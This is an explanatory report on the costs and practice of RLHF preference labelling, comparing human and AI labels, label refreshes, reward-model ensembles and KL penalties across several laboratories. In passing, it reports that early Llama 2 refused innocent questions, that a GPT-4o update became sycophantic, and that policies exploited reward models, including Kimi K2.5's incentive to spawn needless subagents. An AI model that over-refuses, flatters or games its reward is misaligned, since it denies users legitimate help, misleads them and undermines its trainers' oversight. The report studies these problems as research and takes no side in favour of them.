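*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimated that human data cost $1.30 per example, dividing the $60,000 or more that an earlier project had paid crowdworkers by the roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples collected. Those crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful answers, so the estimate is only a rough guide to the price of an ordinary comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the 2026 price at $1 or more per prompt, and sometimes above $10.

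Most of this spread follows from a simple formula:

price = hourly pay × hours per judgement × judgements per label / share of the fee that reaches annotators

Each term varies widely. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *Skywork-Reward-V2*'s annotators spent ten seconds to five minutes on each pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset, required three to five annotators per pair and a written justification from each. It also required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for code. Mercor, which hires experts to train and test models, pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Information's account of a financial document.

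The next table applies the formula, with two thirds of the fee going to annotators. The $15 wage and the one-minute judgement are invented.

| Task | Hourly pay | Time per judgement | People per label | Price per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | $15 | 1 minute | 1 | $0.38 |
| Long answers | $15 | 5 minutes | 3 | $5.63 |
| Legal answers | $400 | 5 minutes | 1 | $50 |
| Legal answers, with cross-checking | $400 | 5 minutes | 3 | $150 |

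Sarr gives a similar range, $5 to $50 for subject experts and over $100 for rare specialists, but cites no source for it.

### Spending on large models

Lambert recalls in the newsletter Interconnects that the old rule of thumb was about 100,000 preferences. Sarr says Meta used more than a million human preference pairs for Llama 2 and puts their cost at up to $670,000.

Based on the Llama 2 numbers and rumours, Lambert estimates that Meta probably spent far more on Llama 3.1, with $10 million to $20 million or more going to preference data for the final model alone. At $0.67 each, that would buy 15 to 30 million labels. If Meta bought about a million, it paid $10 to $20 for each, which is plausible for long answers with several annotators and a labelling company's margin.

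Zhu and Kang estimate in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as the marginal training compute for leading models in 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of labelling companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI with the computing cost of the final training runs of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

The companies' revenue comes from all their customers and all kinds of data, while the computing total leaves out experiments and every model not on the list. The ratio therefore probably overstates what these models' developers spent on labels relative to computing, and it can't be converted into a price per comparison.

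Spending on human expertise is still growing. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, and about 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models. The money pays for model evaluation and other work as well as preference labels.

### Waiting for labels

Lambert's *Preference Data* describes, from experience, a typical contract for preference data that runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. Buyers have to book annotators for maths or coding weeks ahead. They usually discard more of the early batches for poor quality, and hope the model improves by the fourth or fifth week. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, which would buy roughly 750,000 labels at $0.67 each or 50,000 at $10 each.

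A small team can take much longer to collect labels. Fewer than 20 annotators worked on *Skywork-Reward-V2* and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, the 25,600 labels that DeepMind's periodic method used for each refresh would take 9 to 13 weeks, and 200,000 labels would take well over a year.

If the policy keeps training during this delay, the new labels will be less useful because they will describe answers it no longer produces. Pausing training avoids this but delays the project. Lambert adds that inexperienced teams sometimes reach the last weeks of a contract without a better model, and have to keep buying labels on answers from a model they don't trust.

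### Labels from AI

Lee and colleagues estimated that a label from GPT-4 cost $0.06 in 2023, including a second query with the two answers in reverse order. By 2026 the price was below $0.01, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Banerjee and colleagues paid $0.01 to $0.02 per pair, including the cost of writing the conversation and both answers. Almost all of that paid for 32 votes from a judge model, so each vote cost well under a tenth of a cent.

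Cheap AI labels can work well. In Lee and colleagues' study, human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to the supervised model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. Raters had no preference between the two trained policies. But the reward model trained on AI labels correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out human choices, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels.

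Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels at equal cost, using DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The benefit from AI labels levelled off after the first few hundred dollars. For general assistance, $1,000 of human labels barely improved the models. That bought only 769 labels, fewer than the 2,000 or so that Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. With $13,000 of human labels, two of the three models beat the best result from AI labels on general assistance, but none did on summaries.

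A language model judged these results, and it may share some preferences with the model that supplied the AI labels. Two of the researchers also judged 50 comparisons per task, and the language model agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other.

Simply mixing human and AI labels has not helped. Llama's win rate on summaries was 52% to 56% with mixtures costing $13,000, against 59% for human labels alone and 72% for the best run on AI labels. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from adding AI labels to human ones.

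### Sending people the labels that AI probably got wrong

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had more success by choosing which labels people should correct. Their method works like this:

1. GPT-4o labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on its labels.
2. For each pair, they subtract the score of the labelled loser from the score of the labelled winner, and rank the pairs by the result. A large positive gap suggests that the label is right.
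3. A program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, because the reward model strongly disagrees with them.
4. People label pairs from the next part of the ranking, where the AI labels are also often wrong.
5. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that are probably right. The researchers leave out some of the doubtful pairs in between. They then repeat the process.

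They ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, people labelled 6% of the full dataset, and accuracy rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, people labelled 7%, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on the resulting labels with DPO. These are the win rates against the supervised model, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

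| Labels | Anthropic data | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, plus targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On the Anthropic data, accuracy was 75.7% with no human labels. Five rounds of targeted human labels raised it to 87.7% with the full method, which also repeats the human labels and leaves out doubtful pairs. Targeting alone raised it only to 75.8%. The many AI labels seem to outweigh a few human corrections, which may also be why simple mixtures of the two do badly.

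The saving could be smaller with real annotators. Reward models usually predict far fewer than 90% of human choices. Accuracy was 79.3% on Reddit summaries for Lee and colleagues, and 67% to 74% for Anthropic on its own data. So the labels that Xu and colleagues counted as human were probably much more consistent than ordinary people's choices. Xu and colleagues also started from fixed datasets. In a refresh, people would have to correct new labels on the current policy's answers, where the AI labeller might make different mistakes.

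Human guidance also helped in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. After eight rounds of correcting public preference data, the average benchmark score was 83.0 when human-checked examples guided the AI labellers and 74.5 without those examples.

### Computing for each option

Retraining the reward model costs very little. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) used measured training times and cloud prices to calculate a cost of $0.00002 to $0.0003 per example for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained small adapters instead of full models, and the models were policies, but a reward model of the same size should cost about the same or less. At the higher price, one pass over 25,600 labels costs about $8, and one over 200,000 costs $60.

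The DeepMind method avoids retraining on all the labels collected so far after every batch of 64, which would cost roughly $94,000 by the time there were 200,000 labels.

The other options mainly require more computation for each answer the policy writes. Sarr uses a standard rule that training on a token takes three times as many operations as processing it once. Suppose the policy, the reward model and the reference policy are all the same size, and count processing an answer once as one unit. Writing the answer takes one unit, scoring it takes one, and updating the policy takes three, for a total of five.

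| Change | Extra units per answer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy for a KL penalty | 1 | 20% |
| Five reward models instead of one | 4 | 80% |
| 100 small heads on one reward model | less than 0.05 | under 1% |
| Average of five reward models | 0 | none |
| Gradient regularisation instead of a KL penalty | 3 | 60% |

Training time probably increases by less than this, because models generate text one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing a finished answer. The count also leaves out the value function that PPO trains.

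An ensemble and an averaged model both require training several reward models, but at the prices above, five passes over 200,000 labels cost only about $300. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results by repeating the pretraining for each member, which would cost far more.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted operations in actual training runs of a 3-billion-parameter policy on maths problems, with a fixed computing budget. When simple rules supplied the reward, the run with the highest reward used 72% of its computing to update the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, that share was 44%. They attribute the difference to the computing needed for scoring, but an imitation of that reward model that needed little computing gave a share of about 45%, so scoring may not fully explain the difference.

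### A worked budget

The next table estimates in three ways what the labels in DeepMind's experiment would cost. The $10 price is the higher price in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Zhu and Kang assume $100 for one expert-labelled training example. The last row follows Xu and colleagues' method, with AI labelling every pair at $0.01 each and humans labelling 6% of the pairs.

| Purchase | At $0.67 | At $10 | At $100 |
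|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 labels | $134,000 | $2 million | $20 million |
| 20,000 labels | $13,400 | $200,000 | $2 million |
| One refresh of 25,600 labels | $17,152 | $256,000 | $2.56 million |
| The same refresh, 6% human | $1,285 | $15,616 | $153,856 |

If DeepMind's tenfold saving held with human labellers, it would be worth about $120,000 at the lowest price and $18 million at the highest.

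Whether extra computing is cheaper than another refresh depends on the size of the training run. If the run costs C, five reward models instead of one add about 0.8 × C. That is less than the price of the labels for one refresh as long as C is below

- $21,440 at $0.67 per label
- $320,000 at $10
- $3.2 million at $100

Small experiments fall far below all three limits, but larger runs may not. One of the online DPO runs in AERO's comparison took about 22 GPU-hours, or roughly $56 at Sarr's rate of $2.50 an hour. Zhu and Kang report that training MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, cost about $500,000 in computing. In a run of that size, the extra reward models would add $400,000, which is more than the labels for a refresh would cost at $10 each but much less than they would cost at $100 each.

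These limits are too low if each refresh also restarts the policy from the supervised model, which was the safest choice in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The developer then pays for another training run as well as the labels, so a refresh always costs more than the ensemble. But the ensemble can't correct mistakes that all its members share.

Spending more on computing can also reduce the number of labels a refresh needs. At $0.67 per label and $2.50 per GPU-hour, AERO's three runs would save about $74,000 in labels over online DPO and add about $230 in computing, if the label saving held with human labellers.

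### Performance lost to a strong KL penalty

A KL penalty takes little compute to run, but setting it too high makes the policy worse than it could have been. This happened in Coste and colleagues' experiment with a single reward model, and in the maths experiments, where the smaller policy lost eight points of accuracy.

A KL penalty that is too strong can also waste labels. In Aouad and colleagues' formula, the smaller of the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of labels limits the gain. A policy held to 10 nats can therefore gain no more from 200,000 labels than from about 22,000. The other 178,000 would cost $119,000 at $0.67 each and add nothing. The formula ignores constants, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but buying more labels won't help much if the penalty stops the policy from using the information in them.

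Finding a good value for β, the strength of the KL penalty, takes extra training runs. Testing five values instead of one adds about $220 if each run costs $56, and $2 million if each costs $500,000. Developers can tune β on a smaller model first, but the best value may be different for the larger model.

### No comparison under one budget

No published study seems to compare new labels, extra reward models and KL penalties under a single money budget. Banerjee and colleagues compare only kinds of label, and Wilhelm and Kao consider only how to divide computing. In their theory of reward error, Tang and colleagues consider how to divide a budget among prompts, sampled answers and preference data, but they don't compare ensembles with new labels. If every sampled answer costs the same, their bound implies that it is better to sample one answer to each of many prompts than several answers to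 fewer prompts.

Researchers could compare the methods directly by spending $17,000 on each, starting from the same policy and reward model. One team would buy 25,600 labels, another would train and run an ensemble, and a third would tune the KL penalty. People who had supplied none of the training labels would then compare the three policies' answers.

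## What laboratories do, and where practitioners disagree

Laboratories have to choose among these methods without such a comparison, and those that publish their training recipes usually combine several. In 2022 and 2023, laboratories relied on weekly batches of new human labels, but by 2025 at least one large model was judging its own open-ended answers. Practitioners still disagree about how much of the older recipe is necessary.

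### Weekly labels at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a project in which Anthropic updated its reward models and policies roughly once a week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies, and the researchers added the new labels to the old ones before training the next reward models. The researchers had found that reward models became less reliable at high scores. They thought this was because the data contained too few of the high-scoring answers that policies are trained to write.

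The project also had a problem that more labels of the same kind would not have fixed. Some early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything slightly sensitive. For example, they advised users to seek therapy whenever users expressed displeasure. These policies' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the label data, but their helpfulness scores were still well below the top of theirs. To collect harmlessness labels, the researchers had asked crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two answers, so the reward model learned what to avoid but not what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

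Meta also collected labels in weekly batches for the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023), more than 1.4 million comparisons in total. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between answers from two variants of the model. Before training each new version of the policy, Meta gathered labels on answers from the latest existing version, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar kinds of answers. Meta trained five versions, each starting again from the base model. The first few used only rejection sampling, which means fine-tuning the policy on the highest-scoring of several sampled answers. Meta later added reinforcement learning with PPO.

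Training the third version only on answers sampled from the second made it worse at some skills, such as writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta included the best answers from all earlier ones. It says this solved the problem but gives no figures.

To check for overoptimisation, Meta also scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on public preference data. The two models' scores did not diverge, and the researchers suggest that the regular refreshes may have helped. The check is fairly weak because Meta's own reward models were also trained partly on public data.

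Users soon complained that Llama 2 refused innocent questions, such as how to kill a process on a computer. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, from 2023, Lambert linked this to training for too long against reward models that predict only 65% to 75% of people's choices. But Lambert's textbook chapter *Over Optimization* attributes the refusals partly to Meta's data guidelines, which also determined how cautious the model should be. If so, the model would still have refused such questions after training on fresh labels collected under the same guidelines.

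### Llama 3's six rounds

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training, with new human labels collected in each. Annotators compared answers from two different models and recorded how much better the winner was. Sometimes they also edited the winner to produce a third, better answer. Meta discarded pairs of similar quality, which is consistent with its Llama 2 results. The Llama 2 helpfulness reward model predicted 81% of choices when annotators thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

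Meta trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches, so that the preference pairs resembled what the current policy wrote. It also gave annotators harder prompts as the model improved. This is sensible, because Anthropic had found that answers from better policies were harder to tell apart.

Meta used the reward model mainly to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for the next round of supervised fine-tuning, not to supply a reward for reinforcement learning. By the usual best-of-n formula, the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the model that generated them is only about 1.4 to 2.4 nats, so each round gave the policy little room to exploit the reward model. Meta had also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better.

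In early rounds, the training data still contained too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies. Meta wrote rules to remove or rebalance them, but such rules work only for problems that somebody has noticed.

### Averaged reward models at Google

Google has gradually moved away from relying on a single reward model for its open Gemma models. For *Gemma* (2024), it trained a reward model on human comparisons and used a larger language model as an automatic rater, partly to guard against reward hacking. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists three kinds of reward: weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to maths problems.

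Gemma 3 used averaged reward models, a method Ramé and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. The report's description of this stage gives neither the number of models averaged nor a schedule for refreshing them.

### A model that judges its own answers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters described in *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). The model writes several answers to an open-ended prompt, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs against written criteria called rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some aim to prevent reward hacking, and others, written by Moonshot's data team, cover particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the critic on a mixture of public and in-house preference data.

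Moonshot keeps the critic up to date without new human comparisons. During reinforcement learning, the policy also answers questions that a program can check, such as maths problems. Moonshot continuously trains the critic on these answers and the results of the checks, and expects this to improve the critic's judgement of open-ended answers as well.

This keeps the critic up to date with the current policy, but the new evidence covers only questions with checkable answers. If the policy starts opening every story with the same dramatic line and the critic scores that line highly, training the critic to distinguish right maths answers from wrong ones would not obviously lower the score. A new rubric could correct the habit, but only once someone notices it.

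*No More Stale Feedback* (2026), a paper on training agents, also updates a critic alongside the policy. The critic diagnoses an attempt at a task, and the policy then tries again. Second attempts improved more with the critic's advice than without it, and the advantage was larger late in training. That fits the idea that updating the critic helps, but a critic frozen early in training would have been a better control than no critic.

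*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to coding, search and other agent tasks. Rules provide the reward where a result can be checked, and language models also judge qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and appearance. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't specialise in scoring well on just one. This resembles an ensemble, but judges built on similar models can miss the same flaws even when their instructions differ.

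### How little laboratories publish

Outsiders know more about the training recipes of 2022 and 2023 than about current ones. The Llama 2 paper gives the strength of the KL penalty, the length of training and the accuracy of the reward models. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the criteria its reward models apply, but not how often Moonshot updates them. Nie and colleagues' 2026 paper on Meta's chat characters gives much more detail about repeated human labelling, but the reward models it describes date from 2024.

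Lambert's *Preference Data* calls collecting these labels one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and says that the balance of human and AI labels used to train the latest models is unknown. Comparisons of laboratories' methods therefore rely on what the laboratories choose to publish, often a year or more after deciding on those methods.

### Are the rounds necessary or just convenient?

Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2024 that using many rounds of preference training is "likely mostly a practicality". Labelling companies deliver data in batches, and a short training run on each batch lets a team check whether it is on track. Lambert counted five rounds for Llama 2, six for Llama 3.1 and four for Nvidia's Nemotron, and noted that nobody knows whether more rounds would keep helping.

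Old labels may still need to be replaced eventually. Lambert also reports that a team at Hugging Face tried to reuse one model's preference data to train another and failed, though on a small contract. *Preference Data* treats the need for labels on answers from the current family of models as an important assumption, but says this need "is not well documented".

Anthropic and Meta make the stronger claim that refreshes keep the reward model accurate. Anthropic has the better evidence. Besides comparing two label sets of equal size, it asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of a policy taken during training. The policy improved less than the reward model predicted, and the researchers attributed a significant part of the shortfall to the change in the policy's answers. Meta does not describe a run without refreshes for comparison.

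Training Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter policy with PPO took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or 18 to 37 hours. New labels came once a week, so a team that wanted fresh labels for every run would have spent most of its time waiting. But the delivery schedule can't fully explain the number of rounds of training. Lambert counts 14 stages of label collection for Llama 2, and Meta trained five main versions of the policy, an average of nearly three batches per version.

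Researchers with less computing power instead stress the expense of updating the language model. For this reason, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) collects labels in large batches. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls repeated rounds effective but "naturally expensive and time-consuming".

The two sides mostly agree that new labels help, but disagree about which resource is scarce. A laboratory with a labelling contract has to wait for people to label data, while a university group may run out of computing power first. A laboratory could test the remaining question of whether the same number of labels helps more when collected in six rounds than in two. In Wolf and colleagues' small simulation, the gains levelled off after three rounds.

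### Do the labels have to come from people?

Meta has been the most enthusiastic buyer of human judgements. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said in an interview quoted in Interconnects that he would spend "100%" of his alignment data budget on preferences. He was comparing this with paying people to write example answers, so the remark doesn't show that he would choose human labels over AI ones.

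Nvidia replaced much of its human data with synthetic data for Nemotron, and Lambert says most people don't consider the result as strong as Llama 3.1. But the two models differ in many other ways, so their general reputations are weak evidence about the effect of replacing human data.

Moonshot is the clearest example on the other side. Its announcement of Kimi K2, on the Kimi website, presents having the model judge its own work as a way to provide feedback at scale on tasks such as writing a research report. People are still involved, but Moonshot has moved much of their work from choosing between answers to writing rubrics that describe a good answer. It also used preference data to first train the model as a critic.

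Controlled experiments don't consistently favour either side. Lee and colleagues found that AI labels matched human ones on summaries, while Banerjee and colleagues found that the better choice depended on the task and the budget. The disagreement is therefore largely about the task. If a program can check an answer, no human label is needed. For stories or advice, an AI judge relies on what it learned from older human choices, which may not cover the policy's newest behaviour.

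Human labels can also teach a model the wrong behaviour. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, and the model praised a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes in *Over Optimization* that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to being supportive. Fresh labels with the same bias would make the problem worse.

Lambert says many new teams skip human labels because collecting them is expensive and hard to organise. Their choice is therefore weak evidence about which labels make a better reward model.

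### Is a KL penalty necessary?

Laboratories' published settings differ widely. Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, two open projects from 2025 that trained models to reason, left the KL penalty out altogether.

| Recipe | Source of the reward | Limit on the policy's movement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Reward model | KL penalty, β = 0.001 |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Two reward models | KL penalty, β = 0.005 or 0.01 |
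| Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO, 2025 | Rules that check the answer | No KL penalty |
| Kimi K2.5, 2026 | Rules and model judges | Penalty on movement from the previous policy |

Anthropic used a KL penalty, but its researchers wrote that it "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Their policies usually stayed within 100 nats of their starting point, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the score. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that scores 0.1 higher than another has only a 52.5% chance of being preferred.

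Meta considered the penalty useful for keeping training stable and reducing reward hacking. It rescaled the reward model's scores to a standard spread, so at a KL divergence of 100 nats the penalty would have subtracted half a standard deviation from the score for the larger models and a whole one for the smaller models. Meta also stopped runs early when results on held-out prompts suggested it should, and it doesn't separate the effect of early stopping from that of the penalty.

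The success of Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO is weak evidence in this dispute because both used rules to check maths answers. Such a rule stays equally accurate throughout training, however much the policy's writing changes, whereas a learned reward model becomes less accurate. Even with an answer key, dropping the KL penalty isn't always harmless. Accuracy eventually fell in Huang and colleagues' long runs with DAPO, though ordinary KL penalties didn't prevent that either.

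Rules can also be exploited, but in different ways. Kimi K2.5 can split a job among several subagents, models that work in parallel. Moonshot rewarded the coordinating model for starting subagents, which created an incentive to start many without dividing the work sensibly. Moonshot also added a reward for finishing the subtasks, and phased out both rewards during training until only success on the whole job counted.

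Kimi K2.5 is a more relevant case than DAPO, because part of its reward comes from learned judges. For each token, its training objective subtracts

τ × (log(π/π_old))²

where π_old is the token's probability under the version of the policy that wrote the answer, and τ sets the strength. Doubling a token's probability costs about 53 times as much as raising it by 10%. But π_old moves along with the policy, so the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes, like the moving anchor in Asghari and colleagues' method. If a token's probability rises by 10% in each of 25 updates, it ends up nearly 11 times as likely, and the policy has paid only for small steps. Moonshot also ignores the training signal from tokens whose probability has changed too much since the policy wrote the answer, which it found essential for stable training on long tasks with tools.

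So much of the disagreement is about the task and the kind of reward, but part of it is factual. According to *Over Optimization*, a stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL divergence, although training may take longer to reach that divergence. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. Later experiments in which a penalty beat early stopping give Lambert's claim some support, but they compared the best policy from each method rather than policies at the same divergence.

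### Ensembles, larger reward models or more labels

Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. showed that ensembles can delay overoptimisation. The laboratories' recipes suggest that the same resources could instead go to larger reward models or more labels. Meta trained Llama 2 reward models of several sizes on its growing set of weekly labels. Larger models were generally more accurate, and accuracy improved with more labels and was still rising when collection ended. Anthropic also found that larger reward models were harder to exploit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* objects that both ensembles and new labels typically require extra data, models or training stages.

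Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a larger model. These are their win rates for the best of 64 summaries, using ensembles whose members had different pretraining, next to the total number of parameters that have to score each answer:

| Reward model | Parameters scoring each answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five of 220 million | 1.1 billion | 72.1% |
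| One of 770 million | 0.77 billion | 79.2% |
| Five of 770 million | 3.85 billion | 85.0% |
| One of 3 billion | 3 billion | 85.3% |
| Five of 3 billion | 15 billion | 90.0% |

In two comparisons, one larger model did at least as well as an ensemble of five smaller ones and needed less computation to score an answer. The ensemble also required five separate pretraining runs. On these figures, a developer with a small reward model should make it larger before adding others. An ensemble becomes attractive in the case shown in the last row, where the developer already has the largest reward model available and enough computing power to run several. The test involved no reinforcement learning, so the results could differ in a long training run.

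Several laboratories have found less compute-intensive ways to use more than one model. Meta averaged reward models for Llama 3, and Google did the same for Gemma 3. Neither laboratory's description of the averaging gives a figure for how much it helped.

Llama 2 used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. Because they measured different qualities, a gap between their scores did not mean that either was uncertain. Lambert nevertheless called them an ensemble in 2023, and pointed out that it was unclear what to do when an answer seemed very helpful but unsafe. Meta used the safety score if it fell below 0.15 or if the prompt carried a safety tag, and the helpfulness score otherwise. That threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers.

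To filter the fine-tuning data for Llama 3, Meta had a reward model and a prompted version of Llama rate each example. The two often disagreed, and Meta kept an example if either rated it highly, because this found more of the good ones. This is nearly the opposite of applying an uncertainty penalty. A false positive matters less in filtering than in reinforcement learning, where the policy can learn to produce more like it.

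All sides accept that ensembles help when everything else stays the same, but they disagree over what they would have to give up to use them. A research group with a fixed set of labels and a small reward model has few other options, whereas a laboratory that buys labels every week can improve its reward model without running five copies of it.
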